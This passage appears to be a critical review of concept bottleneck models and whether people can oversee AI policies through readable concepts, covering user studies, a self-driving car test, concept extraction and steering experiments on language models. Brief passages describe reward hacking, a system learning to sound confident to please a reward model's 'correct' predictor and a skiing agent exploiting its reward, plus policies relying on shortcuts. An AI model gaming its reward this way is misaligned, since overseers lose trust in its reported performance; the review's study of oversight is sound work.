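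Methods for choosing corrections would need to change too. For a classifier, responsiveness identifies the concept most likely to alter the answer. A supervisor of an agent must also choose when to intervene, and the largest change in action may not produce the largest change in return. The Door Key agent loses a few steps if it turns left instead of right in an empty room, but it fails the whole episode if it takes the wrong action at the door. The concepts chosen during design also matter, since Raman and colleagues found that corrections helped more when the list separated situations that call for different actions.

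The monotonic penalty would be harder to apply to a policy for the same reason. For a classifier, training compares two losses on one image, which takes a fraction of a second. For an agent, training would have to compare two returns by playing out the rest of the episode from the same point, with and without the extra correction. A simulator can do that with extra computation, but a physical robot can't return to exactly the same situation.

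## Whether people can oversee a model through its concepts

The corrections that rescued the tag-playing robots came from an algorithm that was always right, and most other intervention experiments have also used a perfect corrector. This is still common. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) found that correcting concepts improved a model's diagnoses from cancer scans, but lists as a limitation that its simulated clinician already knew which concepts were wrong. A real supervisor has to notice a wrong value and know the right one, and may not bother to change it.

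### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 705 people recruited through the site Prolific. In the study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

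Participants had one of four levels of support. Some worked alone, some saw only the model's answer (the label), and some saw the answer and the six concept values. A fourth group saw all of this and could also click on a concept to reverse it and see whether the model's answer changed. Nobody learned whether their answers were right. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
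|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support helped significantly, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, while the label-only group did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, so these averages are weak evidence that concepts add anything to a plain answer. The model alone would have scored 80%, so even the best groups improved on it by only about three points.

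Average accuracy matters less for oversight than what people do when the model is wrong. On the emails that the model misjudged, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This is the clearest benefit of readable concepts in the study, though it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

There was no such benefit with the birds. The published averages imply that people working alone correctly identified roughly 70% of the birds that the model got wrong, while the three supported groups identified between 50% and 60%. These differences were not significant, but they suggest that the model's wrong answers misled people who didn't know the birds, whether or not they could see its concepts.

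### The people who never edited

Of the people who could edit concepts, 36% in the email task and 35% in the bird task never did. Excluding them made no difference to the email results. In the bird task, it raised the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, which was significantly better than with label-only support (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks can help if people interact with them.

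This comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups, because it sets people who chose to click against everyone in the label-only group, including those who would never have clicked. The figures imply that the people who never edited were right about 77% of the time, so excluding them may just have removed the less careful participants. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection can't explain the whole result, because the same exclusion didn't help on emails. I don't find this very convincing, since care could easily matter more with unfamiliar birds than with emails. Comparing fixed with editable concepts isolates the effect of editing, and that difference was one point on birds and zero on emails.

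People were more likely to change a wrong concept value than a right one. They changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones on emails, and 33% and 5% on birds. But because most values are right to begin with, unnecessary edits can outnumber corrections even at a low rate. If ten of 60 email concepts were wrong, people editing at these rates would fix about two and change four or five that were right. Some of the unnecessary edits were probably experiments, since the instructions invited people to explore.

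What counts as a wrong concept value is also less clear for emails than for birds. When two of the researchers labelled the test items independently, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Bogani and colleagues think that concepts help most when they are easy to identify and the task is hard for people. That is plausible, but their two tasks differed in both respects, and one used text while the other used images, so we can't tell from this study which difference mattered.

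They also explored whether wrong concepts made people less likely to give the right answer, looking only at birds the model had identified correctly. With fixed concepts, each additional concept error multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.72. With editable concepts, the odds hardly changed or rose slightly. One possible reason is that people who could fix a wrong concept saw that the model's answer stayed the same. The two trends differed significantly (p = 0.042), but neither was significant on its own, and no bird had more than two concept errors. The result justifies a larger study but is not yet strong enough to guide design.

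### Blackjack, skin lesions and a lunar lander

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had earlier let people edit concepts in two smaller studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In the first, 104 people, divided into eight groups of 13, played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves based on concepts such as the total value of the player's cards. Half the groups had an accurate model, and half had one that misread some cards because the aces and sevens it was trained on had a different style.

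Seeing the concepts led to significantly better moves than seeing only the suggestion (p = 0.042). Of the 52 people who could edit concepts, 23 did so, and they did not play significantly better than the others. Fewer than half of their 243 edits were simple corrections. Players often set a concept to an intermediate value or changed it several times, apparently to find out what the model was sensitive to. This is a sensible way to learn about a classifier, but on a live policy each edit could trigger an action, so a supervisor who wants to experiment would need a copy of the decision head that isn't connected to the controls.

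In the second study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of skin lesions. The model was right on 70% of the images, and the doctors were right 78% of the time. The seven doctors who edited concepts were about as accurate as the five who didn't. Their edits generally made the concepts more accurate, but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. This fits the earlier finding that correcting only some concepts can leave a decision no better, or make it worse.

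The doctors agreed with 82% of the model's answers on images where they didn't edit the concepts, and with 66% of its initial answers on images where they did. Furby and colleagues infer that editing helped the doctors avoid trusting the model too much. But the doctors presumably edited the concepts when they already doubted the answer, so editing may not have caused the lower agreement.

Both studies lacked important controls. Every doctor could see and edit the concepts, so nobody knows how well they would have done alone or with only the model's answer. The Blackjack players played only their first game without the model, so any later improvement could have come from practice.

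In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) instead measured whether people play better themselves after watching an agent explain its moves. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert agent, then played three more without help. A typical explanation in Connect 4 was that a move gave control of the centre and made three in a row. A separate model matched these explanations to the agent's moves, so the agent didn't use the concepts to choose its moves, and nobody could edit them.

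The Connect 4 study had 75 participants in groups of 15. Those who received concept explanations improved significantly more than those who received no explanation, saw only the next move, or saw numerical values for the moves. The second study had 105 participants, also in groups of 15, and used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires small engines to land a spacecraft. The agent acts so often in this game that an explanation such as "decreases speed" applies at nearly every step, and the full concept explanations didn't help. People improved only when the researchers left out concepts that weren't urgent and combined similar steps into one message, such as one to alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt.

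This is evidence that concepts can teach people a game, but not that people can use them to catch an agent's mistakes, because the agent was an expert and the participants never had to decide whether to overrule it. The Lunar Lander result is still relevant to oversight. It suggests that a display suited to one decision at a time may not work for a policy that acts quickly.

### How many concepts people can check

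Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts in their study because of earlier evidence that long lists overwhelm people. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to mark which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were in a photograph. The participants then used scores calculated from the concepts they had marked to predict which of four scene types a model would choose. Another group saw example images of each scene type instead of concepts.

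| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more of the concepts that were present. They predicted the model's answer only slightly better than people who had just looked at examples. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people how long a list they would accept in exchange for more correct explanations, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. *Clarity* (2026) still had people judge whether a model was right from a display of up to 70 concepts, a maximum meant to avoid overwhelming them.

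Each extra concept added about 1.2 seconds. At that rate, checking Door Key's twelve concepts would take about 22 seconds, and checking the 112 bird attributes used by Koh and colleagues would take more than two minutes. A supervisor might be faster, because the model fills in the values and many of them stay the same from one step to the next. But someone who only skims the list for mistakes may miss more of them. A shorter list would be quicker to check, but it would leave out more of what the policy needs.

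### Correctors who make mistakes

If people can check only a few concepts, the model could choose which ones to ask about. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to do this while allowing for the expert being wrong. For each concept, the model can give a value or hand the question to the expert, at a cost λ that the designer sets. The final answer works the same way. Their training objective favours handing a question over when

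P(model wrong) > λ + P(expert wrong)

Suppose λ is 0.05 and the expert gets a concept wrong 10% of the time. The concept should go to the expert if the model has a 20% chance of getting it wrong, but not if that chance is 12%.

The test used bird photographs and simulated experts, whose answers about concepts reflected how unsure the original annotators had been. Asking the expert about concepts worked no better than asking only for the final answer, which the simulated expert always got right. In one example, the model asked about only five of a sparrow's 112 attributes. Some of the five were hidden by grass or the bird's pose, so a person would also find them hard to judge.

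The rule also gives every concept error equal weight. In a policy, it could have the supervisor check the colour of a parked car instead of a prediction about a pedestrian that is less uncertain but far more important.

Experts may also know that they are unsure. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) let the corrector enter a probability, such as 0.6 for "lung lesion", instead of a definite yes or no. Models trained on definite labels gained much less from such corrections, even when the simulated uncertainty was low. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training made things worse. So a designer who wants to let supervisors express uncertainty has to train the model to handle it.

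### A concept display in a real car

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, came closest to testing whether people can oversee a policy that controls a physical machine. They took a trained driving planner, which scores possible routes and picks the best, and replaced its last layer with a set of concepts followed by a new scoring layer. The concepts were types of situation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A safety driver then tested the car on private ground while a screen showed the probability of each concept.

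In one test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the display showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, but the probability for the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The team later found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had been choosing routes that would have hit them, and that a separate set of safety rules had been stopping the car.

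The cyclist test is the best example so far of a person overseeing a policy through its concepts. The car's behaviour looked safe, and only the display gave the driver a reason to be careful. However, this is an anecdote about one driver, an engineer and a researcher were also in the car, and the same test was repeated many times.

The display was also often wrong. On held-out data, the concepts had a precision of 23%, so more than three quarters of the situations they flagged weren't there. Kenny and colleagues correctly argue that a wrong concept can still explain the car's behaviour, because the planner scores routes only from the concepts. The imaginary stopped vehicle is an example. But they trained the concepts and the scoring layer together, so the concept probabilities could also have carried information that their names don't describe. Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause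 but didn't prove that the named concept was responsible.

Kenny and colleagues then described the three main situations to 120 people online. Those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first impression than those who saw a generic explanation (average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46). This shows that people revise a belief when a display contradicts it. The study didn't measure whether participants would take control at the right moment, or whether they would also believe the display when it was wrong.

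### What a supervisor of a policy would face

In most of these studies, the model pauses until the person responds. A driver supervising a moving car may not have time to check even six concepts. But unlike the people judging sparrows, someone supervising a policy can see what happens next. An agent pushing against a closed door soon looks stuck, regardless of which concepts it predicts.

People seem to rely on a robot's visible progress to decide when to step in. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots supervised simulated robots on three tasks, without a concept display, and tended to step in when progress stalled. Their chosen action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the case, so real people's corrections are far from perfect. Waiting for a robot to stall also doesn't help when the first visible sign of a fault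 is a collision.

Supervisors often have other work to do as well. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors in ten-minute sessions. They had to watch its progress on a map, respond to alerts and guide it when it needed help, while also checking photographs of the objects it had detected. A supervisor with all these tasks would have little time to read concept values.

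A bigger problem with the existing evidence is that it comes from studies in which failures are frequent. Bogani and colleagues gave people one wrong answer in every five items. Driving experiments also make problems frequent, and often alert the driver to them. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each driver received nine requests to take over, each within a minute of the automation starting. A policy that acts ten times a second and makes one serious mistake in 10,000 actions would go about 17 minutes between mistakes, and the supervisor would get no signal of when to look.

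Whether oversight helps also depends on how often the model is wrong. The people who edited bird concepts were right on 91% of the birds that the model got right and 65% of those it got wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, its answers after people's edits are right 86% of the time. If the model were right 99% of the time and people behaved the same way, the edited answers would be right only 91% of the time, because people would turn far more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. At these rates, oversight improves accuracy only when the model is right less than about 88% of the time. People would probably defer more to a better model, but then they might also catch fewer of its mistakes, and none of these studies measured that trade-off.

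Finally, a supervisor has to be able to verify the concepts. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six features were clearly visible, but a policy's concepts may be harder to check. Nobody can read a cart's velocity from a single frame, and a person watching the tag game would have to guess an opponent's strategy, as the robot does. In those cases, the supervisor can't tell whether a value is wrong until the consequences appear.

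Recent studies each cover part of this problem. In *ReShap* (2026), people used a readable policy to predict what an Atari agent would do in selected frames, which tests understanding without time pressure. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) uses data from 41 drivers who took over in a full-size simulator without a concept display. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses 3,585 corrections by 120 people who could interrupt a robot at any time, but the researchers had planned its faulty movements in advance.

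A more direct test would have people supervise the same policy with and without a concept display, make faults rare and unannounced, and compare the returns. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) used part of this method. It showed people the situations in which the choice of action mattered most according to a Pong policy, then recorded the situations in which they took control and whether they were right to do so.

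## Whether named concepts can cover what a capable policy needs

Most of the agents described so far use concepts that people wrote by hand, which is practical only for small tasks. Even for Pong, a simple game with two paddles and a ball, Raman and colleagues built a bank of 228 yes/no concepts. Automatic selection can shorten such lists. They found that 80 of 312 bird attributes came within 0.6% of the performance of the 112 that people usually choose. But selection can't add a distinction that nobody wrote down, and nobody could list everything a robot might need to distinguish in a real kitchen.

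### Features from inside a trained network

One solution is to take concepts from a network that already performs well. It represents an image or a sentence as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. Many of these features respond to something a person would recognise. Training the autoencoder requires no concept labels, but the features it learns have no names.

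*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) works in rounds, selecting a small set of these features to imitate an opaque classifier, which the paper calls the teacher.

1. It fits the features chosen so far to the teacher's outputs and calculates what they fail to explain, called the residual.
2. It takes the images with the largest residuals and finds the parts that the teacher relies on but the new classifier doesn't.
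3. Among the features active in those parts, it adds the one that best explains the residual.
4. It retrains the new classifier, which is linear, and stops when the classifier is about as accurate as the teacher or no longer improves.

On photographs of everyday objects, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped identify chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped identify golf balls. Across six image datasets, the final classifiers used 145 features on average and were 0.4 percentage points less accurate than their teacher models. On five of the six, a linear classifier that used the whole dictionary needed 16 to 60 times as many features. Skin lesions were harder, and the classifier needed 135 features to reach 90% of its best accuracy.

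The classifier can reach an answer using far fewer features than the full set. It adds features in the order they were selected and can stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two features for a photograph of a gorilla and 14 for one of a polar bear.

A small set of features can therefore cover nearly everything a classifier uses, including its mistakes. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it. The method would presumably select a feature for the opponent's paddle if it were applied to a pixel-based Pong agent. Someone could then notice the shortcut, as Delfosse and colleagues did in their SCoBot, but only if the feature were named correctly.

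In the last step, an automated system proposes a name for each feature. It studies the images that activate the feature and edits images to test, for example, whether the feature responds to colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues say a person should still check the names, and leave verification to future work.

In their text experiments, one language model described each feature from the documents that activated it most, and a second used only that description to predict the feature's activation in new documents. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.47 for news articles and 0.53 for sentences from medical abstracts. A correlation of 0.53 means the description accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the feature's activation. These features cover the task well, but a supervisor who relied on their descriptions would often misjudge when the features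 were active.

### Clusters with effects but no names

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, built a Go-playing policy from unnamed groups of positions. The method trains an ordinary agent on a 7 × 7 board, records its activations during play and sorts them into 64 clusters by similarity. It then trains a new policy that receives only the current position's cluster number.

Pravetz calls these clusters concepts and tests them in two ways. The first test replaced the cluster for each of 500 positions with five others in turn, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. In the second test, the agent played a random legal move whenever a particular cluster was active. Without this interference, the agent won every game against GnuGo, a standard Go program.

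| Cluster | Share of positions | Win rate with random moves there |
|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

Disabling C16 cut the win rate by 48.2 points, while disabling C47, the most used cluster, cut it by only 9.4. A display that ranked concepts by how often they were active would therefore put C47 first, even though the win rate depends much more on C16.

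The first test is weaker evidence than it looks, because its design nearly guarantees the result. The new policy receives only the cluster number, so its move can change only when that number changes. The 69.4% measures how often two clusters lead to different moves. The second test shows that random moves do more damage in C16's positions than elsewhere, but it does not show what those positions have in common.

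GnuGo was also a poor test of whether 64 clusters cover what Go requires. Another method Pravetz tried for transferring a policy between agents assigned every position to the same cluster. The resulting policy ignored the state of the board but still won 97.2% of its games against GnuGo.

On the Atari game Breakout, the method's reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as for random play. Pravetz attributes this to the clusters grouping frames that looked alike but required opposite moves, because the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction. Such grouping violates Raman and colleagues' condition that situations with different best actions need different concept values.

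A cluster with a causal effect still needs a meaning that people can recognize before it counts as a human-readable concept. Unlike "door open", "C16" doesn't name anything a person can check by looking at a Go board. To make C16 readable, someone would have to describe its positions well enough for other people to sort new positions correctly, and the agent's moves there would have to make sense given that description. Even then, the name might no longer fit after retraining. When Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starts, agreement between the groupings was only 0.21, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Pravetz suggests adding natural-language descriptions as a future step.

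### Copying an opaque policy

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) distill an opaque policy into a concept-based student. The opaque policy can learn the task without a bottleneck, and the student then learns from that policy's actions, which is usually easier than learning from rewards.

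An obvious way to judge the student is by agreement, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the original. Similar scores do not guarantee agreement, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on 20% of inputs if they err on different ones. The AnyBottle classifier for flowers was more accurate than its teacher, so the two must have disagreed on some photographs.

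In a policy, even rare disagreements add up. If a student has a 99% chance of matching the original at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of matching throughout a 200-step episode is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Once the student takes a different action from the original, it may reach situations the original never visited, where nobody has measured whether the two agree. Many differences in action are harmless, so the student's return has to be measured separately.

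The student and the original policy can also choose the same actions for different reasons. In Pong, the original might follow the opponent's paddle while the student follows the ball. They would agree in nearly every ordinary frame, and the student's concepts would give a sensible but false account of the original. Hiding the opponent would expose the difference, because only the original would fail. Agreement on altered scenes is therefore much better evidence of shared reasons than agreement on ordinary ones.

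Such differences matter less when the student replaces the original policy, as the SCoBot's decision tree does, than when the original stays in control and the student only explains it.

### World models and reward models

A world model predicts what will happen after an action, so that an agent can plan or practise without acting in the real environment. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, added a concept bottleneck to such a model. On LIBERO-90, a set of robot manipulation tasks, the model predicted concepts such as whether a mug is in the microwave with an average accuracy of 91.9%. That average is hard to interpret without knowing how common each concept is, because if a wine glass appears in 8% of scenes, a predictor that always predicts "no" is right 92% of the time.

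Before a robot moves, a readable world model could show a supervisor which concepts it predicts will be true afterwards, which a readable policy can't do. If the model also uses those concepts to make its next prediction, a corrected value could last for more than one step, but so could an uncorrected mistake.

A bottleneck could also go in a reward model, which scores a system's behaviour so that reinforcement learning can train the system to raise its score. The score would then depend on named qualities, such as whether an answer is correct or polite, so developers could see what they were rewarding. But the system would learn to exploit any gap between a quality's name and what its predictor measures. If the predictor for "correct" responds to confident wording, the system will learn to sound confident. Careful naming doesn't prevent this; the skiing agent that stopped between the flags,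 for example, was maximising a reward that people had written in terms of readable concepts.

### Language models with a concept layer

Language models are the largest systems with concept bottlenecks so far. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) began with text classification. They asked ChatGPT to propose concepts for each class, which gave between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset, and used a smaller model to score how closely each text matched each concept. A network learned to reproduce those scores, and a linear layer used its output to classify the text. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on the original concept scores, networks trained on scores that Sun and colleagues had adjusted, and an ordinary network.

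| Dataset | Original scores | Adjusted scores | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News (AG News) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The adjustment removed almost all of the accuracy loss, but it relied on the correct labels. For each training text, it set a concept's score to zero unless the concept belonged to the text's true class. Suppose a news story about a football club's share price is labelled "sport". The concept "stock market" would belong to the business class, so its score would be zero even though the story is about the stock market. The unit would learn something closer to "business story that mentions the stock market" but would still be named "stock market".

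Sun and colleagues also asked people to judge the concepts, and their models' ratings were 1.5 times as high as those of earlier models. In one test, people saw the texts that activated a unit most strongly and judged whether they matched its name. That test would probably miss the problem, because the strongest examples of "stock market" would be business stories that do mention it, and nobody would see the sports story.

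They also built a version that generates text, including a chatbot that detects toxic requests and lets users steer its replies.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took the approach much further. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. To get the concepts, they extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. An automatic annotator then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. The concept layer comes just before the output, and the score for each possible next token is a sum:

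score = contributions from named concepts + contributions from unnamed parts

Anyone can calculate exactly how much a concept added to a given token's score. A user steers the model by amplifying or suppressing that concept.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance, because the amount of training differed too. Madsen and colleagues also tested this effect more directly by training models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and routed more of their output through them.

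This is good evidence against the idea that a concept layer must reduce a model's performance more and more as the model improves. It doesn't show that 33,000 named concepts are enough for a language model, because the unnamed parts can supply whatever the named concepts leave out. The loss in performance may be small partly because the concept layer constrains the model only loosely. Debot and Marra's test, which disables the unnamed parts and counts how many answers stay the same, would give more direct evidence.

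The length of the list is also a problem. People in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues took 1.2 seconds per concept, and at that rate checking 33,000 concepts would take 11 hours. In practice, a supervisor would see only the concepts with the largest contributions, but thousands of small contributions could together matter more.

### Leaving the policy unconstrained

Many researchers would rather train a model without a bottleneck and look for concepts in its activations afterwards. This doesn't reduce performance, and it works on models that already exist. Researchers also don't have to choose a list of concepts before training, because they can search for a new one whenever they need it.

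*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this approach to trained policies. It defines simple concepts as yes/no functions of the situation, combines them with logical operations such as "and" and "not", and compares the combinations with the activity of single neurons. A close match shows when a neuron is active, but testing whether the neuron affects the action requires a further experiment that changes its activity.

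In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) made such changes in robot policies, with large effects. They worked mainly with vision-language-action models, in which one network interprets camera images and a written instruction, and another, the action expert, produces the robot's movements. Miao and colleagues suspected that the action expert's activations contained useful information that its movements didn't fully reflect.

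They ran a robot on a task 15 times, divided the runs into successes and failures, and recorded the activations at one layer. For each group, they measured how much the activations varied in each direction. A direction with variance λ gets the weight

λ / (λ + α⁻²)

where α is a setting. The weight is near 1 when the variance is large and near 0 when it is small. The method then combines the weights from the two groups. In the simplest case, where a direction has weight s in the successful runs and f in the failed ones, the combined weight is

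w = 1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1)

A direction that varies a lot only in successful runs (s = 0.9, f = 0.1) gets a combined weight of 0.82, while one that varies a lot in both successful and failed runs (s = f = 0.9) gets 0.10. When the robot runs again, the program scales its activations part of the way towards these weights, which suppresses patterns that also appear in failures.

This raised success rates by more than 20 percentage points on average in simulation and more than 40 on real robots, without retraining. It also did better than steering along a single direction, steering with sparse autoencoder features, or fine-tuning the policy on the same 15 runs. The real-robot tests covered three tasks, such as opening a drawer, with 15 trials each.

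Fully trained vision-language-action models rarely failed on two of the three simulated benchmarks, so Miao and colleagues used versions from earlier in training. Further training alone might have produced some of the improvement on those two benchmarks. That doesn't explain the gains on the third, RoboCasa, where fully trained policies still failed often enough for the team to use them.

The directions that COAST finds have no names. They separate success from failure, but a supervisor can't tell from them whether the robot misjudged the position of the drawer or the strength of its grip. The method also needs recorded failures, which are hard to collect if a policy rarely fails and unacceptable if failure means hitting someone. Miao and colleagues note that earlier work had edited more recognisable features in such models but had not reported broad improvements in success, so the most effective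 edits on robots so far are ones that people can't interpret.

### What a steering test can show

Steering tests for language models often measure whether a concept can change the subject of a text. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), for example, uses 100 simple concepts, such as "religion" and "war", and the openings of 30 news articles. The model continues each article at several steering strengths, and GPT-4o-mini scores the text for relevance to the concept and for fluency. A high score shows that people can use the concept to change the subject, but not that changing the concept would correct a mistake.

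*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's missed detections could be corrected. A concept-based model, Steerling-8B, and an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to identify urgent medical cases among 400 patient messages and written case descriptions, of which 144 were hazardous. The researchers then tried to correct each model's misses and counted how many correct detections they lost in the process. The Steerling results below cover the 132 hazardous cases that a physician wrote.

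| Model | Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | Suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B | Suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen | Raise sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen | Steer along one direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen | Steer along one direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

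In Steerling, changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones, and both did more harm than good. The best setting for the hazard concepts was off, although their names suggest that switching them on would help correct a missed hazard. Strong steering along one direction in Qwen caught a net 15 more hazards but left three quarters of the missed ones uncorrected. These counts exclude harmless cases, where pushing a model towards "urgent" could cause false alarms.

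This result is bad for Steerling, but it is only a limited test of concept correction. Before any steering, Steerling flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30.5% of the harmless ones, so its answers barely distinguished the two. Basu and colleagues also chose the 20 concepts for each case by how their activations differed between detected and missed hazards. No doctor looked for wrong concept values and corrected them, which is the kind of correction a bottleneck is meant to allow.

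The test was also unfair to sparse autoencoders. Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, although the method is supposed to use only a few at a time.

They also argue that Qwen contains much more knowledge than its answers express, because a simple probe of its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The data may exaggerate this gap. A physician had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished physician-written cases from real patient messages would score about 83%. The actual probe did much better, but some of its success may have come from differences in writing style.

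None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same robot policy. An unconstrained policy has the performance advantage by default, although a concept layer with an unnamed part may reduce performance only slightly. Researchers can search an unconstrained policy for anything, but they have no guarantee of finding the information that determined an action. A strict bottleneck lists every input to the decision head, but it can miss distinctions that the task requires, and its concept values can leak information beyond the concepts they name.

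The difference also affects how to interpret a failed edit. If changing a feature in an unconstrained network has no effect, the same information may still reach the output by another path. In a strict bottleneck, an edit that sets every concept leaves no other path, so the decision must follow from the new values. In either design, a successful edit is weaker evidence that a concept's name is accurate, because random changes can also turn wrong answers into right ones, as they did for Steerling. A convincing test would correct concepts independently found to be wrong, compare the result with random changes of the same size, and count the decisions it broke as well as those it fixed. For a policy, it would also need to measure the return.
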